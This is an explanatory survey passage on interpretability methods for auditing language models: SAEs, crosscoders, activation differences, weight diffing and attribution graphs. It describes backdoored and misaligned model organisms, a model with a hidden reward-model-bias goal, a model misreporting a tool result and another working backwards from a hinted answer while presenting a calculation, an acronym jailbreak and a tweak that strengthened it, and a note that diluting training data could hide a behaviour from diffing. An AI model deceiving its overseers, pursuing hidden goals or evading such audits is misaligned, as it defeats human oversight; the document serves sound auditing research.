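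An SAE is a useful check on the autoencoder's descriptions because it is prone to different errors. It can miss a concept or have a misleading label, but it can't introduce made-up details such as a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported the descriptions, although the descriptions were often too specific for a close comparison. In the Russian example, both tools identified the same concept in the same place. This is good evidence that the activation contains the concept, but a causal claim still needs an experiment, such as changing the prompt or suppressing the direction.

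The Jacobian lens is a more direct alternative to SAEs for routine monitoring, since it can also process every token with little compute and its directions are already labelled with words. Like a sparse dictionary, it can describe part of each activation as a sum of a few directions, but these come from the model's vocabulary instead of being learned. Most of the model's features lie outside that part, so an SAE could still detect concepts that the lens misses. For a concept chosen in advance, such as evaluation awareness, a developer could run the lens, an SAE feature and a linear probe on the same training transcripts and see which flags the most genuine cases.

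## Comparing two models with crosscoders

OpenAI and Anthropic ranked features using a single SAE, which could miss concepts that training had added to the model. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from the model before and after training, so it can in principle show which features the two versions share and which belong to only one.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The paper compares model diffing to code review, in which programmers read what has changed since the last version instead of the whole program. A developer who already trusts an older model could focus on what is new in its successor.

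### One set of strengths, two sets of directions

To train a crosscoder on two models, researchers run both on the same text and record a pair of activations, x₁ and x₂, at each token. One encoder turns the pair into a single list of feature strengths f, and each model has its own decoder:

f = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + b)

x̂₁ = D₁f + c₁

x̂₂ = D₂f + c₂

A feature therefore has one strength on each token but two directions, d₁ in the first model and d₂ in the second. Training makes this loss small:

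L = ‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + ‖x₂ − x̂₂‖² + λ Σ f(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

The sum runs over all the features. The penalty depends on the lengths of a feature's directions as well as its strength, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

The lengths show which model uses a feature. The relative decoder norm is the second model's share of the total:

R = ‖d₂‖ / (‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖)

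Suppose the first model is a base model, the second is the chat model made from it, and activations have two dimensions. A feature for French text has the directions (1, 0) in the base model and (0.8, 0.6) in the chat model. Both have length 1, so R is 0.5 and the feature is shared, even though its directions differ somewhat between the models. A feature for refusing a request has the directions (0, 0.05) and (0, 0.95), so R is 0.95 and the feature looks specific to the chat model. At a strength of 2, it adds 1.9 to the second coordinate of the chat model's reconstruction but only 0.1 to the base model's.

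Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 features of its own, and the two models shared the other 99 per cent or so. Most of the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions that were barely aligned or even opposite. These may be concepts that fine-tuning put to a new use.

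The features exclusive to one model were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues found some interesting ones, including base-model features for conversations that go against Claude's training, but they described their examples as cherry-picked and could not readily interpret most of the rest. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a later Anthropic paper by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that exclusive features tend to be active on many tokens and to respond to several unrelated things.

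### Features that only look new

Many features that a standard crosscoder assigns to only one model are present in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) traces these false positives to the sparsity penalty.

One is shrinkage. Imagine a feature that always fires at strength 1 and stands for a concept that contributes a length of 2 to the chat model's activation but only 0.15 to the base model's. In each model, the crosscoder does best with the direction length ℓ that minimizes

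(contribution − ℓ)² + λℓ

The best length is the contribution minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.4, the length is 1.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. R is therefore 1, so the concept appears to be new even though the base model already had a weak version of it.

The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses separate features for a concept that both models have. A shared feature of strength 1, with a direction of length 1 in each model, adds 2λ to the loss. Two features of strength 1, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, together also add 2λ. Since the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature, the crosscoder may learn the separate ones, and each will look exclusive to one model. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in the same direction.

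A BatchTopK crosscoder drops the penalty, so nothing pushes the weaker direction to zero. Instead, it keeps only the nK strongest feature activations in each batch of n tokens, which leaves each token with K active features on average. Decoupling then becomes wasteful, because two separate features take up two of the nK places where a shared feature would take up one.

To check whether a feature is really specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues measured how well its chat direction explains the base model's activations. They found the multiplier β₁ that minimizes

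Σ ‖β₁ f d₂ − x₁‖²

over many tokens, then the equivalent β₂ for the chat model's activations. If β₁/β₂ is close to zero, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is close to 1, both models have it. Calculating the same ratio for only the part of x₁ that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct detects shrinkage, and calculating it for only the reconstruction detects decoupling.

They compared both kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a feature chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction (an R of about 0.83 or more). The standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer, but most of them passed. Among the 3,176 features with the most extreme norms in each crosscoder, BatchTopK also had more genuine chat-only features. The clear groups that Lindsey and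 colleagues saw in Claude may have been partly a product of the penalty, although nobody has repeated that experiment with BatchTopK.

### What chat training changed in Gemma

The surviving features are easier to interpret than the earlier ones. One responds to questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Another responds when a user states something false. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. For example, a feature for stereotypes has a strength of 48 on a message from someone who dislikes French people and zero on a request for bomb-making instructions.

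Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect the model's behaviour. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat directions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. If adding a set of features brings the predictions closer, those features capture some of what chat training changed.

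Near the start of a reply, where the two models differ most, adding all the BatchTopK crosscoder's features closed 78 per cent of the gap. The researchers ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features by relative norm and split them in half. The top half closed 50 per cent of the gap and the bottom half only 6 per cent, so relative norm identifies features that matter. With the standard crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

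Over whole replies, all the features together closed 59 per cent of the gap between the base and chat models. Adding only the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the chat model to its reconstruction of the base model closed slightly more of it. The dictionary therefore misses at least as much of the change as it captures, except at the start of a reply.

Chat models mark the beginning and end of each turn with special tokens, and 40 per cent of the chat-only features are active mainly on these. Minder and colleagues copied the chat model's activations at those tokens only and used the base model's everywhere else. The predictions were as close to the real chat model's as with the top half of the features, or slightly closer. This much simpler swap needs no dictionary and locates a good part of the change, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to represent at those tokens. The features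 for personal questions and false statements begin to show that.

### Small changes that crosscoders overlook

Chat training changes a model in many ways, but most model organisms learn one narrow thing, such as a secret word or a false fact about baking, and standard crosscoders often miss it. Suppose the base model's activation is (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's is (10, 0.3). Ignoring the second coordinate adds only 0.09 to the crosscoder's loss, while ignoring the first adds 200. Since only a few features can be active at once, the crosscoder uses them all to represent what the two models share.

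Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

L_Δ = ‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)z‖²

Here z contains only features from a reserved 80 per cent of the dictionary. The other features cannot help explain the difference, so the reserved ones must capture it. To strengthen the signal, the researchers also have each model answer 100,000 ordinary prompts, then train the crosscoder on both models' activations on those answers.

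Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The method counted as successful on a model if one of the three reserved features with the highest relative norms met two conditions: steering with it changed the behaviour as expected, and the texts that activated it fitted the training. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five.

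For the models with emergent misalignment, the crosscoder comparison separated two effects of the training. One feature made a model give harmful advice, and suppressing it reduced the harmful advice in misaligned models, though less reliably. The other feature controlled refusal. Strengthening it made models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with jailbreaks.

Kassem and colleagues usually trained the crosscoder partly on the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would not have, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference. When they compared a model with an identical copy, every relative norm stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where none existed. A harder check would be to compare a model with a copy that fine-tuning had changed only in harmless ways.

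A difference SAE goes further and discards everything the models share. It is an ordinary SAE that takes x₂ − x₁ as its input. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared it with a standard crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. The model had learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out the prompts with the trigger:

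score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

The difference SAE's best feature scored about 0.40 at every layer tested. The crosscoder's best feature scored 0.02 or less, except at one layer of one model, where it scored 0.235.

The F1 of 0.40 is the highest any feature could have scored, which makes it better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, and 20 per cent of the prompts had the trigger. So even a perfect feature would be active on only a quarter of the prompts with the trigger, and on no others, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4.

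The comparison is still weak evidence against crosscoders in general. Kumar used the standard penalty rather than BatchTopK and trained on only 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also chose the best of up to 30,720 features by checking them against the trigger, which an auditor would not know. The test therefore shows that the difference SAE had a feature for the backdoor, but it doesn't show that anyone would have noticed that feature.

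### Reading the difference without a dictionary

The difference between two models' activations may be informative enough to read without a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted one model's activations from the other's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens.

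The researchers interpreted each average difference in two ways. They found the words it most resembled, and they added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model to see what the model would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When steered with its amplified difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it mentioned a cosy cat coffee.

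The researchers gave these readings to an investigator agent based on GPT-5 and tested it on 33 model organisms. The agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the organisms after asking the models five questions. An agent without the readings did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. On finer details, the success rates were 30 per cent with the readings and 1 per cent without them.

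Kassem and colleagues compared Delta-Crosscoder with plain differences, using a language model to grade how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both scored perfectly on the secret word. Plain differences did better on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison favoured plain differences in one respect, since the agent using them could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only fixed examples. But plain differences require no training. Delta-Crosscoder's main advantage is that it can split a change into parts, such as harmful advice and refusal, whereas the average difference gives a single direction at each token.

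Researchers can also compare the models' weights. These are large matrices, and any matrix can be written as a sum of very simple ones, ordered from largest to smallest. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeping only the largest of the simple matrices that make up the difference, in the hope that it contains the planted behaviour. A second method exaggerates the differences between the two models during decoding, much like the logit diff amplification that Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5. It can produce words that the fine-tuned model would almost never produce by itself.

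On AuditBench, the weight method did substantially better than the previous best methods on the models trained on invented documents, but barely better than the baseline on those trained on conversations. The models trained on conversations were already the hardest for AuditBench's black-box tools, so the weight method added little on the models where auditors most needed help. The decoding method performed as well as the weight method, and it also worked without the original model, using a model instructed to behave safely as the reference. Kassem and colleagues did not test Delta-Crosscoder on AuditBench, so nobody knows whether it would do better on the models trained on conversations.

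### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

The traces in plain activation differences seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking at every token, whatever the text is about. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary web text improved in two.

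Mixing ordinary texts into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the false facts weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, no agent could reliably identify more than the general topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, even the one-to-ten mixture reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

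Dilution may partly explain the results on AuditBench, since the models trained on conversations were also trained on an equal number of ordinary ones. Someone who wanted to hide a behaviour from this kind of comparison could probably do so easily by mixing other data into the training data.

This method found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and only a partial trace of fine-tuning for a wider field. When the researchers compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before chat training, the narrow subject still dominated the difference, even though the difference now included all of chat training. Tests on model organisms therefore provide little evidence of how well plain differences, or any other method that depends on such traces, would work on a developer's next model.

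### Comparing what the models write

A language model can compare two models by reading their replies, however their training differs. For their baseline, Kempf and colleagues collected both models' replies to 1,000 prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between each pair of replies, a program grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarized each group in a sentence. The SAE method they compared it with also uses only the replies, which it passes through the separate "reader" model used by Jiang and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows how much a simple method can find, but it doesn't test crosscoders.

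On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, the language model and the SAE method both detected the harmful advice. When the language model's description of that advice applied, it always identified the correct model, but it applied to only 3.4 per cent of new prompts. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's replies were shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. The SAE method found patterns specific to finance, such as recommending aggressive growth strategies.

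Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume its user was a woman. They described real side effects of the training, such as shorter and sometimes broken replies, but missed the assumption, which the model almost never expressed on the prompts used. A method that uses the model's activations might have done better. SAE features did in a test by Cywiński and colleagues, who had told the auditor that the secret was the user's gender.

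The test closest to a developer's situation compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which presumably differed in many ways. The newer one used tables in 13.9 per cent of replies, up from 0.7 per cent, and mathematical formatting about twice as often. Both methods detected the change in table use. The language model described it in terms of organizing information, and the SAE method in terms of more frequent pipe and hyphen characters. Neither finding is very relevant to safety, and the method cannot show whether it missed anything more serious.

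### Models from different developers

Researchers often can't subtract an older model from a new one directly. The two models' layers may differ in size, and their tokenizers may split text differently. Crosscoders can still compare them because each model has its own encoder and decoder, and researchers only have to match up the tokens.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Even the 500 features most biased towards Llama in a standard crosscoder had an average relative norm of only 0.89, so none was cleanly exclusive. The researchers therefore set aside part of the dictionary for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. In tests on artificial data, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts, but usually with more false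 positives.

The relative norm of these reserved features is 1 by design, so it can't be used to tell whether a feature is exclusive to one model. To check this separately, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each feature's direction. They steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translation, and had Claude judge how similar the effects were.

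One of Qwen's reserved features controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and suppressing the feature led to a more truthful answer. A Llama feature had a similar effect on claims of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering with each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

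Earlier work had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, and a few questions about Chinese history would have revealed much the same difference between the models. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they also found a feature they had not expected, which controls GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model cite copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This feature is better evidence than the political ones that a crosscoder can reveal something nobody was looking for. However, they compared their method only with other crosscoders, and a language model reading both models' replies might also have noticed the refusals, provided that some of the prompts asked for copyrighted text.

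Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so someone still had to filter them by label and test the promising ones. The results also varied with the random starting point. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, but the American one and several narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screening step, but report that it can work poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version.

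A crosscoder has to be retrained for every new pair of models. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* proposes training one dictionary on four models and reusing it. For a new model, researchers fit only a linear decoder from the existing features to the new model's activations, then train a small SAE on what the decoder fails to reconstruct. In the mousse test described earlier, the first relevant feature ranked ninth with an ordinary crosscoder. With this small SAE, the planted aim ranked first in all six runs across two models.

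### When training changes how features are used

The relative norm can only detect a feature that one model has and the other lacks. Training may instead make a model use an existing feature more or less often, and a crosscoder cannot show this because it gives each feature a single strength per token, shared by both models. Minder and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study.

Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a case where nearly all the change is of this kind. In on-policy distillation, a small student model writes solutions and a stronger teacher scores every token. Developers use it widely to train reasoning models. For each of three teachers, the researchers trained a BatchTopK crosscoder jointly on the student before distillation, the student after distillation, and the teacher.

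None of the features belonged mainly to the trained student. Two of the teachers had 42 and 30 features of their own, none of which the student acquired. To measure how the student used the shared features, Yu and colleagues fed one version of the student into both student inputs of the crosscoder and recorded which features were active, then repeated this with the other version. Between 98.2 and 99.6 per cent of the features the student used often changed in frequency by less than 20 per cent.

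With one teacher, the largest changes involved words that mark a turn in a chain of reasoning. After training, a feature for "Wait" was active 35 per cent less often in the student than before. This was close to the teacher's rate, which was 34 per cent below the original student's.

The crosscoders may have missed some new features, because Kassem and colleagues found that BatchTopK crosscoders missed about half of the planted changes. The crosscoders did find features unique to two of the teachers, so they could detect large differences. The result may also be specific to this kind of training. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Shi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a stronger model's written solutions did add features.

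The changes in use measurably affected performance. Students first trained on examples of the teacher's reasoning scored 22.0 per cent on competition maths after distillation, compared with 17.6 per cent without that training. The initial training added no features either, but it changed how often the student used its existing ones. When the researchers imposed the same changes on the features of a student that had not received the initial training, without changing its weights, its accuracy came close to that of the student that had. Applying the changes to randomly shuffled features did not help.

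Yu and colleagues note that their crosscoder in effect works as an SAE of the student when it is used to compare the student before and after training. Running an ordinary SAE on both versions, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, might therefore have revealed much the same changes in feature use. The crosscoder was more useful for checking whether anything had passed from the teacher to the student, which an SAE of the student alone could not have shown.

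## Attribution graphs built from transcoders

A list of features doesn't show how those features lead to an answer. When Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result, for example, features for deception were active, but tracing the computation pointed to another cause. An attribution graph maps the computation for a single prompt by estimating how strongly the active features affect each other and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method for building one, which uses transcoders instead of SAEs.

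### Why a transcoder suits tracing

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's activation by a matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers through a nonlinear function, then multiplies them by a second matrix and adds the result to the activation. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. They are different from the coordinates of the activation, which people sometimes also call neurons.

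An MLP's nonlinear function makes it hard to trace a path from one SAE feature to another. Suppose two features, p and q, each have a strength of 2 and feed a neuron that outputs ReLU(p + q − 3) = 1. Removing either feature reduces the output to zero, so each seems responsible for all of it. A real MLP has thousands of neurons, and how a feature before the MLP affects one after it depends on everything else that is active.

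A transcoder replaces the neurons. If x is the MLP's input and y is its output, then

f = ReLU(W_e x + b)

ŷ = W_d f + c

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

These are the formulas for an SAE, except that the target is y instead of x. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, and the contributions to a feature add up before it is applied. An earlier feature contributes its strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. In the example, a transcoder feature in place of the neuron would have an input of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, with equal contributions from p and q.

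Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activation at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction at layer l is therefore

ŷ_l = Σ W_{k→l} f_k, summed over all layers k up to l

Training a cross-layer transcoder minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Models often repeat a concept across layers, and the cross-layer transcoder shortens the graphs by merging these repeats. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer.

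The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoders averaged 88 active features per token on the research model and 235 on Haiku.

### From the model to a graph

Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a "replacement model". The best one for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones, which makes this a demanding test but also makes the replacement model a poor substitute for the original on its own.

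To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model in two ways. At every layer and token, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, which appears in the graph as error nodes. These nodes affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the divisors used in normalization. The corrected model's output then matches the original's exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

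With these parts fixed, every connection is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ d_{s,l} · (J_l e_t), summed over the layers l between them

Here a_s is the strength of s, d_{s,l} is the direction it adds at layer l, and e_t is the encoder direction of t. The matrix J_l accounts for the frozen attention and normalization between the two features, which may be at different token positions. Input tokens and error nodes have similar edges, and the final nodes are candidate next tokens.

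Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. For each node, the researchers divide the incoming edges, ignoring their signs, by their total. The influence of one node on another along a path is the product of these shares, and its total influence is the sum over all paths. If A now stands for the matrix of shares, the totals are

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

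The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while keeping 95 per cent of the influence left 236.

Finally, a person labels the remaining features and groups those that play the same role. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one node.

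### A small graph with numbers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A much simplified graph for it, with invented numbers, might have six edges:

| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Dallas" | Texas feature | 2.0 |
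| Error node | Texas feature | 0.5 |
| The word "capital" | "Say a capital" feature | 3.0 |
| Texas feature | "Austin" | 2.5 × 1.2 = 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | "Austin" | 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| The word "Dallas" | "Austin" | 0.5 |

The Texas feature has a strength of 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5, and its connection to "Austin" has a weight of 1.2, so it contributes 3.0. The total score for "Austin" is 3.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 5.0.

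The Texas feature supplies 60 per cent of that score, and "Dallas" supplies 80 per cent of the Texas feature's input. The influence of "Dallas" through the Texas feature is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Its direct edge adds 0.10, for a total of 0.58. The word "capital" has an influence of 0.30, and the error node has 0.12. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at input words rather than error nodes, which here is 0.58 + 0.30 = 0.88. In a real graph for a sentence about telephone interviews, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with ordinary transcoders.

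According to the graph, switching off the Texas feature would lower the score for "Austin" from 5 to 2 and leave "say a capital" unchanged. In Haiku, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

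Part of this agreement is automatic. With attention frozen, the experiment uses the same connection that the graph describes, so a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test. Effects further downstream, especially on the output, are more informative. The researchers usually choose the range of layers where an intervention has the largest effect, and they often have to push features well below zero to change an answer. Ameisen and colleagues take the need for such strong interventions as a sign that their features capture the mechanisms incompletely.

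### Reasoning backwards from a hint

Language models often write out their reasoning, but the written steps may not be how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a problem that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it gave the value as 0.8, which leads to 4.

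The graph traced the 0.8 to features for the user's 4 and for dividing by 5. The model had apparently worked backwards from the user's answer while presenting its steps as a calculation. Suppressing either group of features moved the model away from 0.8, which confirmed that both groups had contributed. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed Haiku calculating the square root of 64.

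The researchers then changed the answer suggested in each prompt. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion, but on the square root problem it always found the correct answer. This test needs no access to the model's internals and would have revealed the dependence on the hint without a graph. The graph also showed the intermediate step, the division by 5. It did not show why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

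### A jailbreak that worked for one sentence

A second prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four harmless words and asked Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spelled. Haiku wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions, and then refused to continue. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it hadn't refused immediately.

According to the graph, separate features produced the letters, and nothing combined those letters into the concept of a bomb before Haiku wrote the word. Features for making a bomb became active only later, after Haiku had written "To make a bomb". The researchers suspected that Haiku had not connected the word with the request for instructions.

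To test this, the researchers activated one of the "make a bomb" features as soon as the word "bomb" appeared, at ten times its later strength, and Haiku could refuse immediately. More general features for the word raised the chance of refusal to at most 6 per cent. This supports the explanation, although the intervention was strong and produced a refusal only when they let the attention patterns change.

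The graph also linked the eventual refusal to features for the start of a new sentence. This suggested that a model told not to use punctuation would take longer to refuse, and adding that instruction did make the jailbreak somewhat more effective. Few people would have thought of this from the original reply alone, though anyone could have tested it by changing the prompt. But the explanation was incomplete. Removing the new-sentence features mostly made Haiku refuse directly when attention was frozen, but made it continue to comply when attention could change.

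### A goal tied to the assistant

The third case is the model from Anthropic's auditing game. The model secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models. Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on it. One feature responded to the invented documents about those biases. It was also active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. Without the conversation format, it was active in only one of the same 100 messages. Training had apparently tied the idea of reward-model biases to the model's role as an assistant.

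One supposed bias was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. In the graph, the bias features combined with poetry features to start the extra verse. Suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48 to 12 per cent. In another example, the model answered a question about law schools, then usually told the user to report crimes (42 per cent of replies) or to vote (56 per cent). Suppressing the bias features reduced these rates to 6 per cent and zero.

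The graph for a third habit, adding chocolate to recipes, was less expected. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "chocolate", but the path from the bias features was weak, and features for herbs and other cooking ingredients contributed more. The model had been trained directly on this habit but had picked up the extra verses without direct training, so some of the chocolate habit had probably become independent of the hidden goal. Even so, suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

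The graph's clearest contribution here is distinguishing these two routes. The researchers needed only a dictionary to find the feature and ordinary steering to suppress it. They also had two advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew the hidden goal in advance, and their transcoder was trained on the same invented documents as the model.

### What the graphs leave out

These cases are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs explained only a small part of what the model did.

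One reason is reconstruction error, which averaged about 11.5 per cent for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for the largest on Haiku. The error can be higher on individual prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. They could see refusal features later in the graph, but not what had activated them. Unusual prompts like this are common in safety work, and a transcoder trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on them.

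Frozen attention is a more basic problem. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's choice of B to a feature that marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because attention had carried that information. The researchers describe many graphs as essentially useless for this reason.

The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. In Haiku, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers need to know what suppressed those features, which a graph of active features can't show. They found the suppression by comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

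A cross-layer transcoder may also reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. In the Copenhagen example, ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph did not show this. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged considerably over more layers.

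The method also takes a lot of manual work. A trained researcher can usually understand a good graph in one or two hours, and checking it takes longer. Labels are a common source of mistakes. The researchers could test simple addition on every pair of numbers up to 99, and they found that a feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" actually responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They expect such errors to be worse for features related to refusal, where no complete test exists. Features can also be too narrow to follow from one prompt to another. Among twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no feature was active on all twelve.

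Lindsey and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the graphs in safety audits. If a graph shows nothing suspicious, they consider this only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Open tools and outside tests

Outside researchers couldn't examine Haiku but could try the method on open models. In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library developed by two of its research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. It takes a model with existing transcoders and calculates the edges of the attribution graph for a prompt. Users can label the graph in a browser, then set features to any value and observe how the output changes. The website Neuronpedia also hosts graphs.

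Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia with researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and Decode. Goodfire also replicated circuit tracing on a simple mechanism. These efforts show that other groups can use the method, although its inventors took part in the Neuronpedia work.

Reproducing a known mechanism with an attribution graph is easier than using one to help someone who doesn't know the answer. On the *Pando* benchmark, graphs built from public transcoders did not help an auditor predict models' decisions.

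### Circuits made of neurons

All of this assumes that the model's own neurons are too hard to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked for the smallest set of neurons that could make Llama 3.1 8B match verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is".

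They measured how well a set of components C explains the behaviour by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To compute m(C), the researchers set every component outside C to its average value. To compute m(∅), they set every component to its average, and m(M) is the value of m for the intact model. If these three values are 3.6, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, measures whether the behaviour disappears when they set only the components in C to their averages.

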